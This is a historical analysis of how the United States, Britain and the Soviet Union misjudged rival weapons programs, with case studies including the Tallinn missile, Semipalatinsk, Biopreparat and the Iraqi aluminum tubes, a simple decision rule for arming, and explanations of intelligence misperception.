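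Documents from 1942 show that fear of a German bomb sped up the American one. Until that year, the fear mostly reflected justified uncertainty, because the two countries were in similar positions and neither could see what the other would decide. Compton's forecast that Germany could have a bomb in 1943 was a misreading. After the British correctly concluded that Germany was not close to a bomb, fear explains less and less of why the American program continued. Groves could still use the remaining doubt to justify continuing, and he did not want to stop.

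### The Tallinn missile and multiple warheads

In the early 1960s American analysts were looking for a Soviet defense against ballistic missiles. In April 1960 the last successful U-2 flight over the Soviet Union had photographed two huge radars at a test range on Lake Balkhash. In October 1961 a Soviet nuclear test nearby disturbed the atmosphere enough to carry radar signals to American listening stations. Analysts could then confirm that the radars tracked missiles, but they had not found a working defense anywhere.

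In July 1964 a Corona satellite returned photographs of two unfamiliar launch sites under construction, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and one near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. In *An enigma behind the curtain*, Manteuffel uses declassified reports to reconstruct what followed. The Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers each, but no missiles or electronics had arrived.

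Analysts could find nothing near either town that needed its own defense. Both lay under the paths that American bombers and ICBMs would take to the main Soviet cities, so the sites looked like part of a barrier. The National Intelligence Estimate of December 1964 found "persuasive reasons" to connect them with missile defense but called any judgment premature. From 1965 the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency held that the sites were probably meant mainly for missile defense.

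They argued partly that the system made no sense as a defense against aircraft. It reached high altitudes, but the United States planned to send its bombers in low, where Soviet defenses were weak. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on those defenses reported only minor improvements at low altitude. Garthoff says that some American analysts, especially in the Air Force, could not understand the missile's high-altitude range and so wrongly concluded that it must have another role. In 1968 the Army and Air Force added that so large an investment was more likely meant to counter missiles, which were by then the greater threat to the Soviet Union.

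A Soviet missile defense would have weakened American retaliation, much as SDI later seemed likely to weaken Soviet retaliation. The United States responded with the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. Decoys or jamming might not fool Soviet radars, but planners could be sure of exhausting the defense with enough warheads. If the Soviet Union had 100 interceptors around Moscow and the United States fired 150 warheads at the city, at least 50 would get through.

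Many officers had disliked MIRV when it seemed a way of saving money. With ten warheads on each missile, the United States could carry 200 warheads on 20 missiles instead of 200, but 20 missiles are far easier to destroy in a first strike. The prospect of a Soviet missile defense gave them a reason to keep all the missiles and put more warheads on them. The Pentagon decided to deploy MIRV in November 1964, four months after the satellite photographs. The first Minuteman III missiles with multiple warheads entered service in 1970, followed by the submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971. Minuteman III alone cost about $12 billion, compared with a total defense budget of $51 billion in 1965.

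The Tallinn missile, which NATO named the SA-5, was an anti-aircraft weapon. A CIA memorandum of August 1967 gave several reasons for thinking so. The missile's radar was developed from earlier anti-aircraft radars and could not handle incoming warheads. Analysts believed that only a nuclear explosion could reliably destroy a warhead, but they had seen no nuclear weapons storage at the sites. The sites also followed the layout of an older anti-aircraft system.

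The CIA also corrected one of its own errors. In February 1966 its analysts had reported a wingless missile with a cluster of boosters, which suggested a fast interceptor for use above the atmosphere. They later realized that a shadow had hidden the wings. A winged missile has to maneuver in air, so this one was almost certainly meant to shoot down aircraft.

The military services were slow to accept the CIA's view. In 1967 the head of Air Force intelligence, Major General Jack Thomas, still thought the system could destroy warheads outside the atmosphere, because many Soviet radar signals were still unidentified. By 1971 no agency dissented. Libya fired several of the missiles at American aircraft in 1986 and missed. Manteuffel thinks the Soviet Union may have designed the missile to shoot down the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber that the United States had cancelled long before.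 If so, the analysts who saw no purpose for the missile were judging it against the wrong American aircraft.

An unsigned CIA memorandum written after the 1967 estimate linked the services' views to their interests. The Army would operate any American missile defense, so a Soviet one strengthened the Army's case for building one. The Air Force would gain money for new missiles, but it also had a legitimate reason to worry, because its missiles would have to get through Soviet defenses. The Navy, whose submarines would fire from directions the Soviet sites did not cover, agreed with the CIA.

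Manteuffel, relying on Ted Greenwood's 1975 history of MIRV, says that the Tallinn sites turned the defense establishment in the program's favor. The timing and public testimony are consistent with this. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited the Tallinn system when he argued for MIRV before a Senate subcommittee in 1967. A hawkish Senate report of 1968 held that without MIRV the United States could beat the defense around Moscow but might not be able to beat the Tallinn system.

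The Soviet Union built 64 launchers for the Moscow defense, but it eventually put the Tallinn system at more than 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, for a total of at least 1,800. In 1966 the United States had about 1,450 Minuteman and Polaris missiles. If every Tallinn launcher could have stopped one warhead, the system could in theory have stopped the entire force.

But when the Pentagon chose MIRV, analysts knew of only two unfinished Tallinn sites and had written in their own estimate that it was too early to judge them. The United States was also right to suspect that the Soviet Union was working on missile defense. The Soviets were preparing a system around Moscow and paraded its interceptor on 7 November 1964. MIRV could also hit more targets, whatever defenses the Soviets had. The Tallinn error probably helped to start the MIRV program and certainly helped to justify it, but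 nobody has shown that the United States would have gone without MIRV otherwise.

Fear of Soviet missile defenses in general also shaped U.S. war plans. In the late 1960s, the Strategic Air Command aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the ICBM force, at Soviet anti-missile sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

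Satellite photographs had ended fears of a missile gap because analysts could count launchers in them. The photographs could not show how fast a missile accelerated or how well a radar tracked a warhead, so they also led to a new alarm.

### Semipalatinsk and the particle beam

In the 1970s American satellites photographed a strange installation about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, at the edge of the Soviet nuclear test area. *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977) described it, citing unnamed officials. The main building was 700 feet long, and some thought its concrete walls were ten feet thick. Workers had dug chambers deep into granite and made curved steel segments for spheres about 18 meters across. Tank cars brought liquid hydrogen. Rings of sensors surrounded the building at one time, and from November 1975 an early-warning satellite recorded seven events that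 officials linked to large releases of hydrogen.

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed the site was for testing a particle-beam weapon, which would accelerate protons or other particles almost to the speed of light and fire them at incoming warheads. His team thought that nuclear explosions inside the steel spheres supplied the energy, giant capacitors stored it, and an accelerator in the main building fired the beam down an underground tube about a kilometer long. They thought the liquid hydrogen helped cool the equipment.

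Most of the experts who saw the evidence rejected the theory. A panel of the Air Force's own Scientific Advisory Board spent three days reviewing it and dismissed nearly every step of the argument. Some members had worked on Seesaw, an unsuccessful American beam project, and Keegan's supporters accused them of assuming that Soviet scientists could not succeed where they had failed.

Keegan's young physicists then worked through the objections one at a time. When the panel said nobody could weld such thick steel, they found that Soviet engineers had a suitable method. When it said nobody could store or carry the power, they found Soviet or American technology that might do so. Their work showed that each component was possible, but not that anyone was using it at Semipalatinsk.

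The theory depended on Soviet success in seven separate technologies. If each had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of being ready, independent of the others, the chance that all seven were ready would be only about 8 percent. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the same point when he said that one worst-case analysis might be right, but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is".

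Keegan retired in January 1977 and took his case to the press. On 2 May, Aviation Week (1977) published an editorial claiming that the Soviet Union might soon have a beam weapon able to neutralize the whole American ballistic missile force. The New York Times (1977) reported the claim the next day. President Jimmy Carter said he saw no likelihood of such a breakthrough, and his defense secretary, Harold Brown, called the claim "without foundation".

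The site tested reactors for nuclear rocket engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it to produce thrust. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) explains each clue using the report of an American who toured the site in September 1992. The building was large because it served three test reactors. The spheres were underground tanks for liquid hydrogen, with concrete filling the gap between steel and rock. The sensors measured radiation from tests in the open air, and the flames came from burning rocket propellant. American analysts had first guessed that the sensors tracked hydrogen clouds, which was much closer to the truth than the later theory that they tracked a beam.

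The dates roughly agree. The CIA's *The Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program* (1991) puts the start of near-full-scale tests of nuclear rocket fuel in 1975, the year the satellite began recording the releases. But Pike points out that the half-dozen or more tests American intelligence reported around 1976 do not match the dates Soviet scientists gave.

The correct answer was hard to reach at the time. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket program before the Soviet tests began, the Soviet Union had not announced one, and Soviet engineers scheduled tests for when photographic satellites were out of view. Pike found no sign that anyone had proposed a rocket-engine site, but Robinson's article lists a test site for civilian power reactors among some 20 rival theories, all of which Keegan's team thought it had disproved. The suspicion of weapons work had some basis, because Soviet scientists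 used one reactor at Semipalatinsk to test ideas for a laser.

Pike argues that the uproar gave the Carter administration the political impetus to expand work on beam weapons. In 1978 the Pentagon began developing Alpha, a chemical laser for use in space. It awarded contracts for Talon Gold, a targeting system, in 1979 and started a project on large mirrors in 1980. All three projects later contributed to SDI.

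Pike relies on the order of events and cites no budget document or official naming Keegan's claims as the reason. The projects were also for lasers, while Keegan had warned about particle beams. The Pentagon had been interested in high-energy lasers for about ten years, and John Allen, a senior research official, had told Congress that they were the most advanced of the beam weapons. The Navy already had a particle-beam program, Chair Heritage, and was seeking $6 million for it in the 1978 budget. It had chosen the design of its test accelerator in July 1976, ten months before the story broke. Some congressional staff were pressing for a single agency to run beam-weapon research, so the publicity may well have helped projects that already had support.

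One small response was clearly aimed at the weapon Keegan had described. Two years after Brown rejected Keegan's claim, the Air Force Avionics Laboratory (1979) assessed the weaknesses of "prospective" Soviet particle-beam weapons so that engineers could look for ways to defeat them.

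## How often was the suspicion right?

Most of the suspicions described so far were wrong. But governments have also missed real weapons programs that civilian institutions concealed, and for much of the 1960s American analysts expected far too few Soviet missiles. These mistakes were often overcorrections for recent mistakes in the opposite direction.

### Weapons behind civilian fronts

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In April 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping them. The two superpowers had removed on-site inspection from the British draft. Leitenberg (2014), in testimony to Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates a massive expansion of the Soviet program to the end of 1971, months before the signing. The program violated the treaty from March 1975, when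 the treaty took effect. It outlasted the Soviet Union, and Leitenberg could not say whether Russia had ever fully closed it.

Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in 1973 as a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, about half its staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes, so a visitor could have seen a lot of real medicine. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions on biological weapons, according to a paper from the National Defense University, an American military college.

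Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight of them were reserve factories that could have begun making thousands of tons of germ-warfare agents within a year of an order. Western governments got their first detailed account of the program in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close it. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, but Leitenberg found proof in Politburo documents that he knew about it. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed.

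The Soviet Union may itself have misread the United States. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 a double agent told the Soviets that an offensive American biological program was continuing in secret. The White House learned of the deception in 1971 and stopped it. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author, Raymond Zilinskas, thought the false stories might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. In 2014 Leitenberg testified that the stories had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the stories enlarged one part of a program that Soviet leaders wanted anyway.

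India's case is harder to classify. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. At the time, engineers in several countries hoped to use nuclear explosions for mining and excavation, but a device that can dig a crater can also serve as the basis for a bomb. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had written in December 1973 that India might develop peaceful explosives, which "would certainly imply that she could produce similar devices for military purposes".

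The committee's earlier forecasts were less accurate. According to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of British, American and West German estimates, the committee overstated in 1965 how quickly India could build a weapon. In 1969 it thought an Indian weapons program unlikely within five years and promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test. It acknowledged that India could secretly prepare a test meant only as a demonstration, and no warning came before India's 1974 test.

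India did not turn the device it tested in 1974 into a usable weapon that decade. It seems to have committed itself to military explosives in 1980 and decided on an arsenal in 1989, and it did not test again until 1998. In 1974 it would have been years too early to conclude that India was building an arsenal, but accepting the official description of the test as peaceful would have meant missing the weapons it made possible.

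Iraq's program was plainly military. Iraq began pursuing uranium enrichment soon after it went to war with Iran in 1980, and it misled inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In November 1990 American analysts had seen no coordinated weapons program and judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered several enrichment projects and learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

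### The aluminum tubes

Iraq's concealment before 1991 influenced how American analysts interpreted its purchases ten years later. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy. Such tubes could serve as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier atoms move outward. They could also serve as bodies for small artillery rockets.

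The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they suited centrifuges poorly and were probably for 81-millimeter rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department. But Army experts on conventional weapons told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the agency's analysts more confident in their conclusion.

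The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the official inquiry into the failure, describes how the CIA explained away contrary evidence. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, CIA analysts called this a cover story. Once they believed this, almost nothing Iraq could say or show would have counted as evidence against it.

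In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, most US intelligence agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department rejected the aluminum tubes as evidence but agreed with the overall judgment because Iraq was also buying magnets and other dual-use equipment. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that judgment.

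After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991, and concluded that the aluminum tubes were for rockets. Iraqi engineers had asked for unusually precise tubes because their rockets were inaccurate, and because some of them feared a demanding boss and wanted to look as if they were solving the problem. Some questions about the precision remained, because Iraq had previously used less precise tubes and, shortly before the war, accepted cruder ones from its own factories.

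The commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start from the hypothesis that Iraq was hiding weapons, but blamed them for becoming so sure of it that they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had none. During 2002, analysts worried about another surprise like that of 1991. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their conclusions.

A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted analysts for not looking at Iraqi behavior "through an Iraqi prism". Iraq had moved from concealment to greater disclosure, but according to excerpts in Time, its old habit of "cheat and retreat" made its new statements hard to believe. Iraq's earlier lies were a good reason to distrust it, but they were not evidence about what the tubes were for.

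### Too few missiles

The missile gap made American analysts wary of high forecasts, and in the 1960s their forecasts were too low. Garthoff compares the NIE forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the actual numbers.

| Year of estimate | Forecast | For | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 |
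| 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The Air Force was usually the most alarmed agency, but its 1964 estimate of 600 to 900 launchers was also too low. The estimates improved slowly, and in 1968 the agencies still forecast no more than 1,500 launchers for 1978. The last two actual figures in the table would probably have been higher if the superpowers had not agreed in 1972 to limit their missiles.

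Satellite counts of missiles already in the field were accurate. Analysts erred by assuming that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred in protected silos would do. Garthoff finds the assumption hard to understand because the United States, which also said it wanted to deter an attack, was deploying more than 1,000.

Even during the missile gap, analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles facing Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought it needed 250 launchers for these missiles, but it had 709 by mid-1964. They cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and assumed that Soviet planners did too. This mirror-imaging led them to forecast too many intercontinental missiles and too few shorter-range ones.

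### Did Americans always overestimate?

By the early 1970s many American critics of the arms race believed that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet plans, and that the United States built weapons against the exaggerated threat, which forced the Soviet Union to respond. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the claim that the Pentagon exaggerated. He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defense secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972. He chose these because the secretaries used them to justify their budgets.

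The midpoint of the predicted range was above the actual number in only 2 of the 51 cases, and the top of the range reached it in only 9. Wohlstetter then excluded launchers already built or under construction when each prediction was made, and found that the Soviet ICBM force had grown three times as much as the midpoints implied.

He also denied that overestimates must lead to a buildup. A threat that looks overwhelming can discourage a government from answering it. Robert McNamara, for example, opposed a large American missile defense because the Soviet Union could easily build enough missiles to overwhelm it. An underestimate could encourage an ambitious program that would have looked futile under an accurate estimate.

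Wohlstetter disproved the claim that Americans always overestimated, but his figures are weaker evidence that they usually underestimated. The 51 predictions cover only four kinds of weapon in one decade, and many rest on the same mistaken assumption that Moscow would settle for a small force. They also begin just after the missile gap ended, so they leave out that overestimate. Wohlstetter himself thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes correctly, and he warned against going to the opposite extreme.

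The best-known reply came from Paul C. Warnke, a former defense official, in 1975. Warnke did not dispute the figures, according to his grandson's paper, *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019). He thought a lead in nuclear weapons had no military or political use, and compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill". His example of imitation was multiple warheads, which the United States developed to beat Soviet missile defenses and the Soviet Union then copied. He proposed that Washington suspend many of its new programs and wait to see whether Moscow did the same.

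Garthoff's figures support part of Warnke's case. The United States stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967 because putting more warheads on each missile was a better way to expand its force. In 1980 it still had 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Wohlstetter's count of launchers leaves out this growth, but he had other evidence, including a long fall in American spending on strategic forces.

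The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, complained that opponents of new nuclear weapons still rely on the "action-reaction" account and that few people challenge it.

### Team B and the window of vulnerability

When the Soviet force outgrew the forecasts, critics accused the CIA of complacency. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let a panel of outsiders write a rival estimate from the same secret data. The panel, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

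Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. The panel expected 500 of the new Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It described a relentless military buildup just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending. It also warned of Soviet particle-beam weapons, which Keegan thought he had found at Semipalatinsk. Team B even treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound as ominous, much as CIA analysts would reason about Iraq in 2002.

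Stephen Rosen of Harvard defended the Team B exercise. He accepted that some of its projections were wrong, but thought it had forced analysts to recognize that Soviet leaders might see nuclear weapons differently. This is a reasonable defense of having a rival team, since the CIA had badly misjudged how many missiles Moscow wanted, but it does not make Team B's conclusions any better.

Team B's conclusions quickly leaked to the press but had little effect on the official estimates, which were becoming too high for other reasons. In late 1977 and early 1978, two new Soviet missiles performed better in tests than analysts had expected, and the analysts then overestimated the missiles' accuracy. They forecast that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos.

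The United States did not expect to have its new missiles until the middle or late 1980s, and supporters of those missiles called the interval a "window of vulnerability". According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), they argued that the Soviet Union might use it to expand its influence even without attacking. By early 1984 American intelligence agencies had corrected their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, and they later moved the predicted danger to the early 1990s. But Moscow could never have won easily during the window, because American submarines and bombers could have retaliated even if every silo had been destroyed.

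The overestimates lasted longer than the underestimates that Wohlstetter had found. Garthoff reports that in every year from 1974, when Wohlstetter published, to 1986, the agencies overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. From 1978 to 1985 even their lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high.

### How likely must a threat be?

Some officials knew they might be wrong and still thought it safer to arm. A simple rule can test that reasoning. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, F the loss to a government from arming against a threat that is not real, and M the extra harm it suffers from being unprepared for a real one.

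The expected cost of arming by mistake is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is p × M. Arming is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose, for illustration, that failing to arm against a real threat does 99 units of harm (M) and arming against a false one does 1 (F). Arming is then the better choice once the probability that the threat is real passes 1 percent. A government that followed this rule could raise many false alarms for every real threat and still be acting sensibly, so a long list of false alarms does not prove that anyone decided badly.

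If arming also provokes the rival into building weapons it would not otherwise have built, F might rise to 20, which would raise the threshold to 20/119, or about 17 percent. For a threat with a 10 percent chance of being real, the expected loss from arming is 0.9 when F is 1 and 18 when F is 20, while the expected loss from doing nothing is 9.9 in both cases. The government should therefore arm in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence about the rival is the same.

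American estimators believed that an overestimate would bring only "over insurance", a view Garthoff criticized. That view leaves out any Soviet reaction, so it in effect assumes that F is little more than the price of the extra weapons. A reaction could raise F, but it could also lower it if, as in Wohlstetter's point about discouragement, the rival gives up when it sees a large response. The rule does not show which reaction is more likely.

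Garthoff also objects that analysts took over a decision that belonged to policymakers. Suppose an analyst thinks a threat has a 5 percent chance of being real but reports 20 percent to be safe. A policymaker whose threshold for arming is 17 percent will then arm, although the analyst's real estimate is far below it. The policymaker already allowed for the danger of missing a threat by setting the threshold below 50 percent, so the analyst is counting that danger a second time.

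F also depends on the response. Extra reconnaissance does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but a needless war can do as much harm as the threat it was meant to prevent. If F equals M, the threshold is 50 percent. Justifying closer surveillance of Iraq in 2002 therefore required much weaker evidence than justifying an invasion.

### Why nobody has a base rate

To use the rule, a government needs a value for p, and knowing how often such suspicions have been right in the past would help it choose one. The closest thing to an answer comes from Miller (2021). *Learning to Predict Proliferation* checked American judgments made between 1957 and 1966 about which countries were seeking, or would seek, nuclear weapons. The counts below are calculated from percentages in its online appendix.

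| Judgment | Right, 1957–58 | Right, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country seeks or will seek the bomb | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| The country does not or will not | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |

Analysts were right in 156 of the 199 judgments, or 78 percent, with 26 false alarms and 17 missed cases. Miller concludes that they learned from their early failures, since false alarms fell from more than half of their positive judgments to about one in six.

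These figures do not apply directly to a rival's dual-use program, partly because 40 of the 199 judgments concern West Germany and Japan, both American allies. Analysts also judged the same countries repeatedly, so the judgments are not independent. Miller excluded another 54 judgments, about a fifth of the original total, because analysts had hedged them with words such as "might" or "could," so no outcome could prove them wrong.

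Other scholars read the nuclear record differently. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees the Iraqi error as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* reports that the agencies it compared habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. The cases most relevant to this report involve that expectation.

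The famous cases are an even worse sample. Most studies of nuclear intelligence follow one agency watching one program, usually to explain a failure. Historians have less reason to write about a suspicion that analysts examined and dropped, or one that proved correct and surprised nobody. Programs that stayed hidden do not appear at all. The West learned the extent of the Soviet Biopreparat program from a defector, and the extent of Iraq's enrichment program after winning a war. Without those events, both countries might still be counted among those that had given no cause for alarm.

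## Why do capable governments make this mistake, and how does it become an arms race?

The famous misreadings are a poor guide to how often governments err, but the archives show in detail how these errors arose. Robert Jervis, who made the security dilemma central to his field, gave the most influential explanation. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he argued that people fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, an idea he developed in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He did not think the habit foolish, because an analyst who changed his mind at every odd report would be useless. But the same evidence can fit several beliefs, so an analyst can keep finding support for a false one for years.

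The long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959 is an example. Garthoff recounts that the US Air Force took the pause to mean that the missile had no problems and that Moscow was already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought Soviet engineers had run into trouble. The radar record fitted both views, and it did not become clear until 1961 that the Air Force was wrong.

Jervis also thought the errors lean in one direction, with officials tending to see other states as more hostile, more centralized and better coordinated than they are. An official who sees a rival this way will tend to read its accidents and compromises as parts of a plan.

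### Where the errors come from

Observers often treat a program they cannot explain as proof of a hidden purpose. Soviet specialists correctly calculated that the Space Shuttle would not save money, assumed that NASA must know this too, and inferred that the Shuttle had some other purpose. That inference is strong only if governments rarely fund uneconomic projects in good faith. The Soviet government soon became a counterexample when it approved Buran, even though its own institutes had found that such a craft made little economic sense. The specialists also assumed that the Americans had a single plan, when NASA, the Air Force and politicians trying to please voters had all shaped the Shuttle.

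When evidence is short, analysts fill the gaps by mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks and acts as their own side would. American analysts treated their own estimate of how many bombers Moscow needed as a Soviet goal. A State Department collection shows that they also relied partly on "US analogy" when they assumed that 60 to 80 percent of operational Soviet ICBMs could be ready for use in mid-1960. The analogy may be fair for missile reliability, since rockets fail for much the same reasons everywhere, but it cannot show how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted.

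A government can also assume that its rivals see it as it sees itself. Jervis argued that officials who know they mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone fears them, so they read a rival's precautions as hostility. Dean Acheson made this error when he agreed that only an aggressor need fear NATO. This error matters more for arms races than the others do, because it leads a government to treat a rival's defensive reaction as new evidence of hostility.

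Analysts also tend to see what their specialty has prepared them to see. An expert on atmospheric reentry concluded that the Shuttle was built to dive on Moscow, while an institute interested in beam weapons concluded that it was built to test such weapons. Jervis used the term "evoked set" for whatever is on a person's mind when a message arrives, and he thought sender and receiver were likely to misunderstand each other when their evoked sets differed. Expertise does not always mislead, though. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, a spaceplane designer, called the dive study nonsense.

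Interests also bias estimates, but not always upward. The US Air Force forecast a large Soviet missile force, which would have helped it get more missiles of its own. In Britain, Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer, who reviewed military intelligence in 1960, suspected the Royal Air Force of the opposite bias. A large Soviet missile force would make British bombers look obsolete, so the air force might want to play it down. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) quotes Templer's remark that no air force could be expected "dispassionately to assess the effect of rockets" on its reason for existing. The Air Ministry took this as a slur and replied that discussion among the intelligence agencies would expose any bias. Templer was an army officer, so he was not a neutral judge either.

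The observed government often adds to the confusion. Soviet secrecy hid weakness as well as strength, and Nikita Khrushchev used it to boast about missiles he did not have. It also hid innocent explanations, such as the nuclear rocket engines at Semipalatinsk. A CIA paper drafted in 1968 blamed the missile gap mainly on the burst of Soviet missile and space activity that began in the summer of 1957, and conceded only that the agencies' estimates had "contributed". The agency was defending its own record, but Khrushchev's boasts would have been far less convincing without real launches.

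### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge intentions

Most of these examples come from intelligence officers and engineers, who advise on weapons but do not usually decide whether to buy them. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares the evidence that such advisers and political leaders used to judge a rival's long-term intentions. She read more than 30,000 documents on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term.

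She tested three explanations. One is that observers infer intentions from military strength, so a build-up looks hostile. Another is that they look for actions with serious consequences for the state taking them, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, because a state can make empty promises whatever its intentions. Her own explanation is that observers are selective about the evidence they use. Leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid experience, especially meetings with the other side's leaders, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually weapons.

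President Carter and his advisers drew different conclusions from the same Soviet behavior. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table sorting that behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military strength. Brzezinski already distrusted Moscow more than Carter or Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, did, and he soon read Soviet involvement in Ethiopia as part of a larger design. Vance saw it as opportunism. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else since he took office. He also felt personally betrayed, because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and come home pleased with their understanding. Vance called the invasion an aberration and did not change his view of the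 Soviets.

None of the three men cited the large Soviet military build-up of these years to explain his view of Soviet intentions, but the intelligence agencies relied on it heavily. The stronger and more confident an agency thought the Soviet Union was, the more aggressive a foreign policy it predicted. Yarhi-Milo noticed that this reasoning was sometimes circular, because analysts assumed certain intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then used those forces to infer intentions. The bomber estimates of the 1950s were circular in the same way.

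In the other two cases, leaders again relied on personal impressions, with mixed results. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and judged him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Britain's military chiefs were counting German weapons, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Half a century later, meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still considered it expansionist despite Gorbachev's concessions.

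In Yarhi-Milo's cases, intelligence agencies were far more likely than leaders to see a rival's weapons and conclude that it was hostile. This weakens a common account of the spiral, in which each side's leaders reason that way. Leaders can still order weapons because a rival is strong, without having decided what it intends. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, since that would require knowing what Soviet and German leaders intended. All her observers were in Western democracies, so the findings may not apply to Moscow or Beijing.

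### The British and the Soviet missiles

The missile gap was close to a natural experiment, because British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately. In 1956 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which drew up Britain's agreed estimates, thought that Soviet engineers might finish testing an ICBM in 1960 or 1961. American agencies had a similar estimate until Sputnik, when they moved the date forward by about two years. In 1960 the British still expected the missile to enter service in 1961 or 1962.

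O'Daly credits the British with several better assumptions. They expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it, and they found no evidence of serial production. By 1959 they also had intelligence, from a still unidentified source, that the Soviet Union had slowed its ICBM program to give priority to spacecraft. The American Hyland panel considered that possibility that year but still expected hundreds of missiles. The British committee collected Khrushchev's claims and wrote in January 1960 that he "frequently exaggerates". When the Soviet press announced that missiles with a range of 8,000 nautical miles were in production, the committee replied that its evidence did not confirm this.

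British analysts made alarming estimates too, saying in May 1959 that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of ICBMs by 1962. Satellite photographs and the spy Oleg Penkovsky improved both British and American estimates, and the British forecast of 85 to 100 ICBMs for 1963 was close to the later count of 91.

British analysts did much worse on the shorter-range missiles that could hit Britain. In 1959 they were tracking the SS-3, which had a range of about 650 nautical miles and could reach Britain from East Germany. An agent had photographed a train there carrying eight long trailers like those used for the missile in a Moscow parade. The analysts calculated that East Germany had enough liquid oxygen for about 100 missiles, and guessed that the Soviet Union might have 700 to 800, but it deployed only 48.

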